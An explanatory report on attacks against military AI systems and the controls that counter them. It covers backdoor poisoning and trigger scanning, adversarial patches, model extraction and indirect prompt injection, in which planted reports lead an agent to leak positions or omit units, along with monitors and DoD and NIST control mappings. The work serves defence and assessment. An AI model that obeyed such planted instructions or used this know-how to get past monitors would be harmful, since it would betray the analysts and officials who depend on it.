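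The most thorough control is a file format such as safetensors, which holds only numbers and their labels and so gives the loading program no commands to run. Smith and Ingram consider the alternatives to the risky formats limited, and say that developers care more about performance than security. If a project must use a risky format, they recommend enforcing safe loading and opening new models first on an isolated machine. None of these measures affects a backdoor, because it consists of the same numbers in any format.

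DoD lists its controls by phase of the project rather than by attack. The pairing below therefore follows from what each control does.

| Attack | Controls | Codes | What can get past them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data injection | Provenance records, supplier review, dataset screening | SR-4, SR-6 | Poison from a trusted source |
| Data manipulation | Two-person approval, change logs, integrity checks | CM-5(4), AU-12, SI-7 | Two employees acting together |
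| Logic corruption of the training program | Code review, change control | SA-11(1), CM-3 | A change that reviewers misjudge |
| Tampering with finished weights | Fingerprints, signatures | SI-7(1), SI-7(15) | A change made before signing |
| Code in a model file | Data-only formats, no automatic execution, isolated loading | SC-18(4), CM-7(7) | A backdoor in the weights |

Dataset screening has no control code of its own. The closest is probably SI-10 (input validation), which DoD lists for systems in use but not for model development.

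### Suppliers and parts lists

DoD requires its organisations to hold suppliers to the same security standards as themselves, and to review them again whenever they release new functions. Repeat reviews matter for the detector because each retraining is a new chance to poison it. A review can establish that the contractor vets its labellers and restricts access to its server, but the reviewer does not inspect the photographs themselves. Neither DoD nor Smith and Ingram gives a figure for how often supplier reviews or provenance records catch a poisoned source.

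A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a product, and DoD wants one included in the evidence for each model. Its main use is after someone discovers that a component is malicious, when a ministry with such lists can quickly find the systems that contain it. For an AI system, the list should also name the datasets and any ready-made model the developers built on, since these can carry an attack just as a code library can.

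A list of component names alone would not be enough to detect a counterfeit. Smith and Ingram explain that in 2022 attackers put a counterfeit PyTorch component in a public repository under the same name as the real one, and the installation program picked it because it gave that repository priority. If the list had also included the component's source and fingerprint, comparing them with those of the genuine component would have exposed the difference.

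### Screening data and scanning models

A poisoned picture can come from a reputable source, so the contractor also needs to examine the pictures themselves. Liezenga and colleagues built a screening tool that uses a small model trained to compress and rebuild ordinary photographs. The model rebuilds unfamiliar patterns badly. The tool divides each picture into small areas, measures the rebuilding error in each, and flags the picture if the largest error is much higher than usual.

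The tool's score is the chance that it rates a random poisoned picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On pictures of military vehicles it scored 0.941, against 0.902 and 0.538 for two existing methods. The tool was trained on everyday photographs, which helps defence organisations because they may not have a large military dataset that they know to be clean.

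Even a tool with a good score leaves people many pictures to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it catches 90% of poisoned pictures and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and that 100 of the contractor's 20,000 pictures are poisoned. It flags 90 poisoned pictures and 1,990 clean ones, so only about one flagged picture in 23 is poisoned. People can check all 2,080 by hand, but the ten poisoned pictures the tool missed remain in the set. The tool would also miss the four hundred relabelled tank photographs, because it looks only for visible patches and those photographs are genuine apart from their labels.

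A buyer who never sees the training data can only examine the finished model. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a programme on this problem in 2020. Its final report, by Reese and colleagues, describes two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, if the examiner has similar clean and backdoored models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off a backdoor's hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing power, but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's tests.

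The programme also measured how well a simple probe of a language model's internal activity detected when a backdoor was active. The probes averaged 0.935 on the same scale as before. They scored 0.998 if the planted response came directly after the trigger, and 0.865 if it could come at any later point. However, Reese and colleagues report that the testers trained each probe on examples of the trigger it had to detect. A buyer doesn't know the trigger, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often a blind search would succeed.

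A blind search may still show an examiner where to look, even if it doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method tested on backdoored models that other researchers had built. One model turned abusive whenever a prompt began with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor.

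Recovered triggers are difficult to interpret in images too. One team in the competition mentioned above reconstructed triggers as pictures, and 100 people tried to identify each from eight options. Reese and colleagues report that 92% recognised a clownfish but only 5% recognised a texture of elephant skin, which is worse than guessing. Scanners may also find triggers that nobody planted, because models learn false shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass. The buyer can act on a weakness without first settling whether it was deliberate, since an enemy can exploit either kind.

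Reese and colleagues conclude that methods that work on images often fail on language, and that large language models have too many possible inputs for traditional detection to work. They also conclude that nobody can yet be certain of removing a discovered backdoor without harming the model's normal performance. They advise organisations to combine careful data sourcing, provenance checks, filtering and monitoring, and to test models with a dedicated red team.

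### What a signature proves about a purchased detector

To sign a model, the contractor computes the file's fingerprint and uses a secret key to create a signature from it. The military recomputes the fingerprint from the file it received and uses the contractor's public key to check it against the signature. A match shows that the file has not changed since somebody with the secret key signed it, but the file could already have been compromised by then.

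A signature protects a model from alteration after signing, but it does not reveal a backdoor planted earlier. Suppose a foreign intelligence service slips photographs into the training set that plant a backdoor in a detector. The contractor trains and tests the detector, finds nothing wrong and signs it, and the military verifies the signature. Everyone has followed the rules and the signature is valid, but the detector contains the backdoor. The same can happen to software if an intruder gets into the system that builds official releases. Smith and Ingram cite errors in the setup of TensorFlow, another widely used AI framework, that would have let an attacker create malicious releases this way. If the build system also signs its releases, the malicious release carries a valid signature.

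Suppose the military fine-tunes the detector on photographs from its own flights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the contractor's signature no longer matches and the military has to sign the new version itself. Engineers then compress the model for the drone's small computer, which produces a third file with its own fingerprint. The military should keep all three files and a record of how each was made from the one before. Otherwise, an investigator who finds a backdoor in the drone's model can't tell whether it came from the contractor, the fine-tuning or the compression.

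Evidence from language models mostly suggests that fine-tuning a detector on clean pictures may not remove a backdoor planted through the contractor's data. Souly and colleagues saw one backdoor fade slowly under further clean training, but the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted survived a full course of it. Neither team studied detectors, so it would be prudent to assume that the backdoor is still there after fine-tuning.

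Fine-tuning gives the enemy a second way to attack. The flight photographs show enemy vehicles, so an enemy who knows that the photographs are used for training can choose what to park in view. The military could use a provenance record to confirm that its own drone took the pictures, but not to tell whether the enemy had staged the scene.

What else the military can do depends largely on what it bought. If the contractor hands over the photographs, labels and training program, the military can screen the data, review the code and retrain the detector on its own machines. It can also keep the data and screen them again when better tools appear, which gives it an advantage over an attacker who had to choose the poison before those tools existed. If the contractor hands over only a signed file, the military can scan the weights and test the compressed version with as many odd markings and objects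 as its testers can think of. A trigger that nobody thought of could still remain, and the authorizing official has to accept that residual risk or refuse the system.

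## Attacks on a model in use, and their controls

After an authorizing official accepts a system, an enemy can still attack it through its inputs, some of which the enemy supplies. Anyone who can query a model may also learn things from its answers that its owner meant to keep secret.

### Evasion

Training shifts the weights to make the model's error smaller. In evasion, the attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the picture to make the error larger. The standard formula is:

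maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the picture, f is the model and y is the correct answer. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker adds the change δ to the picture, and ε limits the size of that change. If a pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, no pixel may change by more than 8 steps, which a person would hardly notice.

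A toy model shows why such small changes matter. Suppose it adds up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and reports a tank if the total is high enough. Random changes of one brightness step per pixel mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 1. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all move the total the same way, for a combined shift of 100.

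An attacker without the model's weights can submit pictures, watch the model's answers and adjust the pictures. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, find a change to a picture that fools it, and try the same change on the real target. This can work because different models learn similar boundaries between classes.

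Real attackers often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. A ministry that tests its detector only against attacks calculated with a formula could therefore overlook simple physical methods, such as the use of mud, netting or a tarpaulin.

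### From pixels to paint

An enemy who wants to hide a tank from a drone can change only what is on or near the tank, but he can change that part of the drone's picture as much as he likes. Researchers call this kind of change, which is limited in area but not in strength, an adversarial patch. The patch also has to work after printing, in sunlight and on a moving camera, so the attacker looks for a pattern that works on average over many random rotations, sizes and brightness levels.

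Du and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested printed patches on cars seen from above. They had full knowledge of the detector and searched for patterns that lowered its confidence that a car was there, penalising colours that a printer can't reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. They put the patches on or around three cars, filmed the cars in a side street and a car park, and compared the detector's average confidence with and without the patches.

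The detector's confidence fell by 25% to 80% across the combinations of car, place and lighting in the paper's table, though its text gives 85% as the upper end. For the same white car in the sun with a patch on its roof, confidence fell by 71% in the side street but only 25% in the car park. That difference could decide whether the patch works. If the detector normally gives the car a confidence of 0.90 and reports anything above 0.50, a 71% loss leaves 0.26 and the detector doesn't report the car, while a 25% loss leaves 0.68 and the operator still sees a box.

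Digital tests were a poor predictor of the best patch placement. When Du and colleagues added patches to images digitally, strips around the car lowered confidence more than a patch on the roof, but in tests with printed patches, the roof patch worked better.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) repeated the digital part with the same type of detector. Their table of printed-patch results contains the 2021 figures, so only their digital results are new evidence. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds the right objects and falls when it makes false reports. Without a patch, the detector scored 56.2.

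| Placement | Score with a random pattern | Score with an optimised patch |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20.0 | 6.0 |
| Three strips around the car | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| Two strips beside the car | 39.7 | 10.9 |

The random pattern on the roof caused a drop of 36 points, compared with 50 for the optimised patch. Most of the drop therefore came from covering part of the car, which an enemy can do without any knowledge of the model. Woo and Lee advise against simulating weather while optimising a patch, because patches made that way lowered confidence less. But in the same experiments those patches lowered the precision score more, so the conclusion depends on the measure used.

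An American experiment had a very different result. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) hired a drone photographer to follow a Jeep around a desert property in California, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They tested four versions of one detector. When they inserted their larger patch by computer, the precision score of the version trained on drone pictures fell from 71 to 2, while a random pattern of the same size left it at 71. They then printed patches on sheets up to four feet square and fixed them to the Jeep or laid them along its route. In 22 video sequences, they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

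They suspect that scale was the main reason. When they shrank a digital patch to 89.5% of its size, it stopped working. They had optimised one patch on satellite images in which it would have covered a square of ground 48 metres wide, about forty times the width of the printed sheet. Some printed patches did fool the detector in close-up photographs, so printing alone hadn't ruined them.

Hartnett and colleagues conclude that the real-world threat may be overstated, but they prepared their attacks less thoroughly than Du and colleagues did. They varied the size of only one patch during optimisation, and used pictures from other places. Du and colleagues optimised their patches for the scene of the attack and filmed from lower down, at about 40 and 60 metres according to Woo and Lee. An enemy who has recovered a detector from a crashed drone and knows which road his column will take is closer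 to the attacker in Du and colleagues' study. Neither team tested a military vehicle against a fielded detector, so a ministry can't use either study to determine a failure rate for its own drone.

People can wear patterns too. *VFACamou* (2026) describes a method for designing clothing meant to deceive both a drone's detector and a human observer, and reports significantly lower detection rates on several detectors. Deceiving the human observer matters because a bright patch that hides a soldier from software may make him conspicuous to the operator.

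### Defences against evasion

Adversarial training adds altered pictures with their correct labels to the training set. At each step, a program searches for the change that most increases the current model's error, then trains the model on the altered picture. A ten-round search makes each training step take roughly eleven times as much computing. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the finished model is usually less accurate on ordinary pictures. The contractor therefore has to decide how many unpainted tanks the detector may miss in exchange for finding more painted ones.

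Certified robustness replaces testing with a mathematical guarantee. In randomized smoothing, a program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and takes the model's most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, no change below a certain size can overturn it. The guaranteed size is:

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the answers split 90% to 10%, then R is 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels' colour values. A patch that shifts all three colour values of 1,000 pixels by 0.5 therefore has a size of about 27, more than forty times R. The certificate is valid for faint changes across a picture, but it gives no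 assurance about a patch painted on a turret.

Formal verification uses logic to prove that a network gives the right answer for every input within stated limits. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as promising, but say it requires a lot of computation and is hard to apply to large networks.

A ministry can also add a heat camera, so that the enemy has to deceive two sensors. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ordinary camera misses 60% of painted tanks and the heat camera misses 20%. If their failures are independent and either camera can raise an alarm, the pair misses 12%. Their false alarms also combine, so rates of 3% and 4% become about 7%, and the small drone has to carry and power a second camera. The failures may not be independent. Vassilev and colleagues cite some papers in which models that combine several kinds of data resisted attack, and others in which attackers defeated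 such models by altering every kind of data at once.

Defences that pass fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapt to them, and one group that Vassilev and colleagues cite got past 13 such defences. A defence may also be of little use outside the field it was developed for. Shipp and colleagues found that most methods that work well in computer vision and spam filtering have limited success in network defence. When NIST presented the first edition of its taxonomy, Vassilev dismissed any claim to have solved these problems.

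### What GARD and SABER have tested

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two programmes on this problem, the earlier being Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences worked only against particular attacks, and the programme was meant to develop broader ones. Its researchers released a dataset of physical patch attacks and a testbed called Armory. Researchers can use Armory to test a defence against known attacks, then change the scenario to see whether the result holds (DARPA, 2021). Armory relies on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme and that Hartnett and colleagues used to make their desert patches.

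GARD was due to end in fiscal year 2024. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek of DARPA said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's chief AI office. Neither he nor the programme's page gives a figure for how much these defences reduce successful attacks. An organisation's assessor still has to measure how well a defence works, though the tools help with this.

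The later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is to build a red team that attacks military systems under realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* notes that researchers usually test attacks in settings much more controlled than a battlefield, and concludes that the operational risks "remain largely unknown". Nobody has shown publicly that patches work against fielded systems, or that fielded systems resist them.

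SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan lasting about two years. After four months of preparation, the red team is to spend nine months on four exercises against unmanned ground vehicles, and then repeat the work with drones. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, said earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data links and the software between them. DARPA quotes him as saying nobody has fully explored how an adversary could combine such attacks.

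No SABER results appear to be public yet, and contractors joined recently. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026) announced in May a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. Until there are results, an authorizing official has to rely mainly on civilian experiments and any tests the ministry runs itself.

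### Learning secrets from a model's answers

Model extraction, or copying a model from its answers, can be exact if the model is very simple. If the model's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, there are three unknown numbers, and three well-chosen queries are enough to calculate them. A neural network has millions of weights, so the attacker usually settles for a substitute that gives the same answers as the original on most inputs. The attacker can then search for evasion patterns on the substitute without sending further suspicious queries to the owner.

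A query limit slows an attack that relies on repeated queries. If the attack needs 1,000 queries and each account may send 200 a day, an attacker needs five days with one stolen account but only half a day with ten, so the limit has to apply to groups of accounts that behave alike. The limit also blocks a legitimate analyst who needs more than 200 answers in a day during a crisis. The owner can hide the confidence scores and return only labels, but Vassilev and colleagues describe evasion methods that need only labels. For the detector, protecting the drone probably matters more, since the enemy normally can't see the detector's answers before capturing a drone.

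Model inversion, which Vassilev and colleagues call "reconstruction", recovers features of the training data from a model's answers. An attacker might recover a rough picture of an enemy vehicle from the detector and learn that somebody had photographed a prototype. Language models can also repeat passages from their training text. If the contractor trains the assistant on secret reports, any user might receive a sentence from one of them. It is safer to keep the reports in an archive that checks each user's clearance before passing any text to the model. The assistant must then search the archive before every answer, which slows it down.

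Even membership inference can be revealing, because a photograph's presence in the training set may show that a drone flew over a certain valley. The usual measure is the attacker's advantage:

advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

If an attacker tests 100 photographs from the training set and 100 others, and labels 60 of the first group and 45 of the second as training photographs, his advantage is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. Guessing gives an advantage of 0. Because advantage is an average, it can be low even when there is a serious leak. An attack that identifies 1% of training photographs and mislabels only 0.01% of the others has an advantage of about 0.01, but the photographs it labels as training photographs usually are, if the attacker tests similar numbers of each. Testers should also report how many records an attack identifies at a very low false-positive rate.

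Differential privacy can limit the advantage. During training, a program caps the influence of each record on the weights and adds random noise. The guarantee states that adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. (This ε measures privacy loss and has nothing to do with the ε in the evasion formula.) It follows that:

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

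The attacker's advantage can't exceed 0.05 at ε = 0.1, or 0.46 at ε = 1. At ε = 8 the limit is 0.999, which guarantees almost no protection, although real attacks may fall well short of it. An assessor therefore learns very little from a contractor's statement that it "uses differential privacy" unless the contractor also gives the value of ε.

The guarantee also weakens when several records reveal the same secret. If forty photographs show one hidden airfield, the ε for the airfield as a whole is forty times the ε for a single photograph. An ε of 0.1 then becomes 4, and the limit on the advantage rises from 0.05 to 0.96. The noise also reduces the model's accuracy. Because it can obscure what the model learns from a few examples, accuracy is likely to fall most for rare vehicles, which may be the ones that matter for a military detector.

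### Chaff and running up costs

Aircraft drop chaff, a cloud of metal strips, to fill a radar screen with false echoes. An enemy can do the same to an AI system by feeding it large amounts of worthless material. Shipp and colleagues describe attacks that provoke false detections so that users can't get valid answers. The patches in the desert study did something similar in digital form. On drone pictures, the larger patch ruined the detector's precision by producing many false boxes, but the share of real vehicles that the detector found fell only from 77% to 73%.

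The harm depends on how many boxes people can check. Suppose an operator can examine 60 boxes an hour, and a valley contains 20 real vehicles and 400 cheap decoys. If the detector can't tell them apart and the operator checks them in random order, she finds about three real vehicles in the first hour. A heat camera would help if the decoys were cold, but the enemy could put heaters in them. The software could also group similar boxes and show one from each group, but a real tank parked among decoys might end up in a group that nobody opens.

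Energy-latency attacks use inputs that make a model run much longer or use much more power than usual. Vassilev and colleagues report such attacks on vision and language models, and the attacker only needs to be able to submit inputs. On a small drone, the extra computing drains the battery and delays the processing of each image. A planted document could make the assistant run a long series of searches. If an ordinary request uses 2,000 tokens and the manipulated one uses 500,000, the manipulated request takes as much capacity as 250 ordinary ones.

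A firm limit on time, output length and tool calls for each request controls this attack even if nobody recognises it. The limit may also stop legitimate long jobs, such as comparing a year of reports, before they finish. The system could raise the limit only when an analyst requests it for a named task, so that documents from outside can't raise it.

### Prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions and can try many wordings. Vassilev and colleagues describe a chatbot that refused a request containing a forbidden word but complied when the user drew the word with typed characters. Training the assistant to refuse certain words would therefore not be enough. On a classified network, however, the attacker is an insider or someone using a stolen account, and ordinary access control limits who that can be.

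In an indirect prompt injection, such as the planted report, the analyst who asks the question may be innocent. The attack is possible because the language model receives the owner's rules, the analyst's question and the captured document as one sequence of tokens. Database programmers dealt with a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs data, such as a customer's name, as a command. A language model has no equally strict separation, only a learned tendency to give some parts of the sequence more weight than others, and an attacker can try to overcome that tendency.

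Input validation works best when a valid input has a fixed form. For example, a program can reject a date whose month is 14. An intelligence report, however, may contain any sentence. Captured orders consist largely of commands, such as "move to the bridge by dawn", so a filter that removed everything resembling an instruction would also remove the intelligence.

A manipulated model can do more harm if it has tools than if it can only give bad answers. NIST's taxonomy has a separate class for attacks that compromise connected resources, which for the assistant include the database of unit positions and the message system. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, the hidden instructions may get into the notes and still affect its work after a clerk has deleted the document. If it sends messages that a colleague's assistant reads, the instructions can spread to that assistant. Anyone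 cleaning up after such an attack therefore has to examine the notes and the sent messages too.

### Controls for an agent

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access that its current task requires. An assistant answering a question about bridges doesn't need to send messages, so the software can withhold that tool. The assistant should also search with the clearance of the analyst who asked, rather than with an account that can read everything. This is less convenient for the analyst, who has to send messages herself or ask an administrator for more access when her task changes.

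Another approach keeps untrusted text from steering the agent's actions. One model receives only the analyst's request and writes a plan. A second model, which has no tools, reads the documents and returns facts in a fixed form, such as a unit name or a grid reference. Ordinary code carries out the plan and checks each step, for example by requiring that a message's recipient come from the analyst's request. A hidden instruction might still corrupt a grid reference, but it can't add a recipient. This design rules out useful tasks whose next step depends on what a document says, such as "read the report and follow up whatever looks important".

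The matrix applies such controls to three things that the planted report might tell the assistant to do.

| Control | Send positions to someone without clearance | Search endlessly | Leave a brigade out of a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message tool for this task | Blocks it | No effect | No effect |
| Plan made from the analyst's request alone | Blocks it | Mostly blocks it | No effect |
| Analyst confirms each message | Blocks it if she notices | No effect | No effect |
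| Limit on time and tool calls | No effect | Limits the cost | No effect |
| Analyst checks the original reports | No effect | No effect | May reveal it |

The omitted brigade is the hardest case, because the assistant takes no forbidden action. The assistant could summarise each report separately, so that hidden instructions in one can't affect what it extracts from the others. If another report mentions the brigade, it will then appear in the answer. But 50 reports would need 50 separate runs, and the assistant may miss connections between reports. Separate summaries also don't help against a false report planted by the enemy, which needs no hidden instructions. NIST's first edition classed false information in a source that an AI system absorbs as an "abuse" attack. Analysts faced the same problem before computers, and they still have to ask where a report came from and whether another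 source supports it.

Human confirmation takes time and attention. If the assistant drafts 300 messages a day and each check takes half a minute, the analysts spend two and a half hours on approvals and will probably start approving messages without reading them. If only messages that leave the team need confirmation, say 12 a day, the checks take six minutes. The request should show the recipient and the exact text, because a manipulated assistant could mislabel a harmful message as routine.

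To compare such controls, testers give an agent a set of ordinary jobs, plant instructions in some of the material, and record how often the agent finishes a job and how often it obeys the planted instructions. In a hypothetical test of 100 jobs, an unprotected agent finishes 80 and obeys the planted instructions in 30. With a defence, it finishes 70 and obeys in 2. A tester who reports only the drop from 30 to 2 leaves out the ten jobs the agent no longer finishes. A 2% success rate for the attacker may also still be too high. If an enemy plants 30 documents and each has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

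### Why most alarms are false

An organisation can also install a monitor that examines each input and raises an alarm if it suspects an attack. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is an attack, that the monitor detects 99% of attacks, and that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. Out of a million inputs, 100 are attacks and 999,900 are harmless:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
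| Harmless inputs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about one in a hundred, are real attacks. At two minutes each, checking them all takes nearly 340 hours. If the software blocks every flagged input automatically, it withholds about a hundred harmless documents for each attack it stops, and some of those documents could contain urgent intelligence.

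Better detection hardly helps, because a monitor that caught all 100 attacks would still raise 9,999 false alarms. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more. At 0.01%, there would be about 100 false alarms and 99 real ones. The organisation could also use the monitor where attacks are more common. If one captured document in a hundred contains an injection, about half of the original monitor's alarms on captured documents would be real. However, the attack rate is an estimate, and the 99% detection rate comes from attacks that the testers already knew, so the organisation should keep the limits on the assistant's tools even when the monitor raises no alarm.

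## How controls are matched to attacks

A system's owner picks a long list of security controls from a standard catalogue, and an authorizing official then has to judge whether those controls protect against the attacks the system will probably face. American agencies have written several documents to help officials do this, and some connect controls to attacks much more closely than others.

### From the catalogue to an authorization

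SP 800-53 is so general that the armed forces need a rule for choosing among its controls. They use CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security policy for the government's military and intelligence systems. According to DoD, an October 2023 memorandum requires all DoD organisations to select controls using CNSSI 1253, even for systems that aren't national security systems.

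The owner first categorises the system by rating how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. The assistant would probably rate high on confidentiality because it searches secret reports. Integrity may matter more for the detector, because a wrong label can get people killed. CNSSI 1253 gives a starting set of controls for these ratings. The owner then tailors this set to the system and records every change in a security plan.

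Next, the owner puts the controls in place and an assessor checks them. Unfixed weaknesses go into a "plan of action and milestones", a list that the owner must resolve. The authorizing official reads the file and decides whether to authorize the system. If the owner has skipped steps or lacks evidence, DoD allows only a limited authorization with conditions. After approval, the security team must review the controls at least once a year.

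A model can inherit controls from the infrastructure layer. For example, if an AI assistant's server already requires a smart card at login, the team that builds the model can cite that control instead of building its own. But an inherited control protects only the route it covers. The smart card requirement would not stop an attack in which a planted report enters the archive through a clerk who has logged in properly.

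*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that authorizations in the US Army, Navy and Air Force routinely take three to six months or longer. In January 2026 the secretary signed a memorandum that calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. It also sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Many of the duties described above come from departmental instructions, so the board could probably waive some of them to get a model into use quickly. Congress is also pressing for speed. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a section that sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorize cloud-hosted systems.

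### The Defense Department's tables

DoD's guide is meant to help owners tailor their controls for AI. It draws on interviews with experts within the department, threats from ATLAS and original analysis. The guide divides the work into four phases, with two tables for each. The first table lists threats and describes in general terms how to mitigate them. The second lists controls by code and marks whether each applies to the infrastructure layer, the model or both.

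An enhancement is an extra requirement that strengthens a control and has its own number in brackets, as in SC-28(1). The counts below include each enhancement as a separate entry.

| Phase | Threats | Controls listed |
|---|---|---|
| Design and acquisition | 1 | 15 |
| Development | 4 | about 200 |
| Deployment and use | 23 | about 120 |
| Monitoring | 3 | 5 |

In the design phase, the only threat is an adversary compromising the supply chain. DoD advises organisations to set standards and identify trustworthy vendors, and asks for an intelligence assessment of whether the system gives troops a technical advantage that needs extra protection. Because there is only one threat, a reader can easily see what the 15 controls are for.

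The four threats in the development phase are poisoning, unauthorized access, bad configuration and the use of stolen training data to build a substitute model. The list of controls is so broad that some entries address none of these threats. Privacy notices, for example, do nothing against poisoning. One control on engineering principles has 33 enhancements, such as "reduced complexity" and "secure defaults", and these make up about a sixth of the list.

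The DoD guide lists 23 threats to systems in use, ranging from evasion and model extraction to denial of service and cost harvesting. It covers mitigation in a single paragraph, where DoD advises organisations to secure the environment with configuration control, identification requirements, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. The list of about 120 controls that follows applies to the whole phase. This gives roughly 2,800 possible pairs of threat and control, and the guide doesn't mark which controls address which threats. An official who wants to know what protects the detector against a painted tank will find input validation on the list, along with password rules, the transport of storage media and training for contingencies, and has to work out which of them would help.

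The threats are of different kinds, probably because ATLAS describes the steps of a campaign. The enemy carries out "Train Proxy Model" on his own computers, where American controls can't reach him, so the system's owner can only make it harder for him to get the answers or data he needs. "Continue Training After Deployment" is a decision by the owner, and "Misconfiguration" may not involve an attacker.

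The monitoring phase repeats three of the deployment threats: evasion, chaff and cost harvesting. Its five controls cover continuous monitoring, trend and risk analysis, vulnerability scanning and incident tracking.

The crosses help divide up work, since the team that runs the servers can see from them that the contingency plan is its job. But some of the crosses for models are puzzling. DoD marks the automatic logout of inactive users for the model alone, although a set of weights has no users to log out. The entry makes sense only if "model" includes the software around it.

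DoD calls the tables "a reasonable starting point" and leaves each organisation to select what suits its system. Sorting controls by phase avoids repetition, because many controls help against several threats and would reappear in a list for each one. But an official can't use these tables to show that a particular attack has a matching control.

### Evidence for the model

Because a model has no authorization of its own, DoD sends it through a shorter process called "Assess Only". The team works out which security requirements apply, tailors the controls and assesses the model against them. It then collects the evidence, including a record of how the developers trained the model. An assessor reviews this evidence alongside the infrastructure layer's file before it goes to the authorizing official.

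If the drone's computer board has its own authorization, the detector's evidence goes into the board's file. If the board went through Assess Only, the evidence goes into the package that contains the board's assessment. DoD also requires the full authorization process for weapon systems, including autonomous vehicles, so some drones will need it too.

Adding a model to an approved system doesn't usually require a new authorization, although the official can insist on one and should if the risk has changed. This suits a detector that the contractor retrains every few months. But each new version then depends heavily on the quality of the assessment, and DoD acknowledges that nobody has a single answer to how much evidence is enough.

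According to Courtney, each service's test authority sets its own standards for sample sizes, statistical methods and adversarial tests. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force model that predicts engine failures, its testers would start again and would not even have to read the Air Force's results. A detector might therefore pass one service's tests and fail another's with the same weights.

### Mappings that begin with the attack

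*SAFE-AI*, the MITRE framework by Kressel and colleagues, divides a system into four parts. Starting from the threat, its tables show which SP 800-53 controls address each one in each part, and they discuss possible mitigations and the residual risk. The framework requires an answer to every risk in at least one part, which gives a reviewer a simple way to look for omissions. It also includes more than thirty pages of interview questions and answers for assessors.

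Kressel and colleagues advise treating the assistant's model as secret if somebody fine-tunes it on secret reports, a concern with no close parallel in ordinary software. If the assistant only reads the reports while its weights stay fixed, the model itself can't leak them later. Developers usually move software from less protected test networks to better protected live ones. A team that copied the fine-tuned assistant back to an unclassified network for testing would be moving secrets there too, perhaps without realising it.

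MITRE wrote *SAFE-AI*, and nobody is required to follow it. NIST's overlays would carry more official weight, but they are unfinished. NIST updated its project page on 20 October 2026, but the latest draft there is still a January outline for predictive models such as the detector. In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to issue the first full drafts by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027.

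In the outline's method, NIST's staff first match the attacks in NIST AI 100-2 with controls in SP 800-53. They then identify the controls that an organisation should already have because they belong to the standard set for moderate-impact systems. Finally, they adapt the controls to a use case. The entry for each control gives the phases in which it applies, the assumptions behind it, advice on applying it to AI and the index numbers of the relevant attacks.

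A reader can therefore look up an attack by its number. Evasion, number .022, appears under four of the eleven sample controls: analysing the impact of changes, modelling threats, setting quality metrics and reusing lessons from earlier projects. The metrics could keep a weak detector from being used in flight, because NIST doesn't expect anyone to deploy a model that doesn't meet them. None of the four would warn an operator that the tank below has a pattern on its turret. The entry on automated monitoring comes closer, and its text mentions evasion, but it doesn't list evasion's number. None of the samples include the two numbers for backdoor poisoning.

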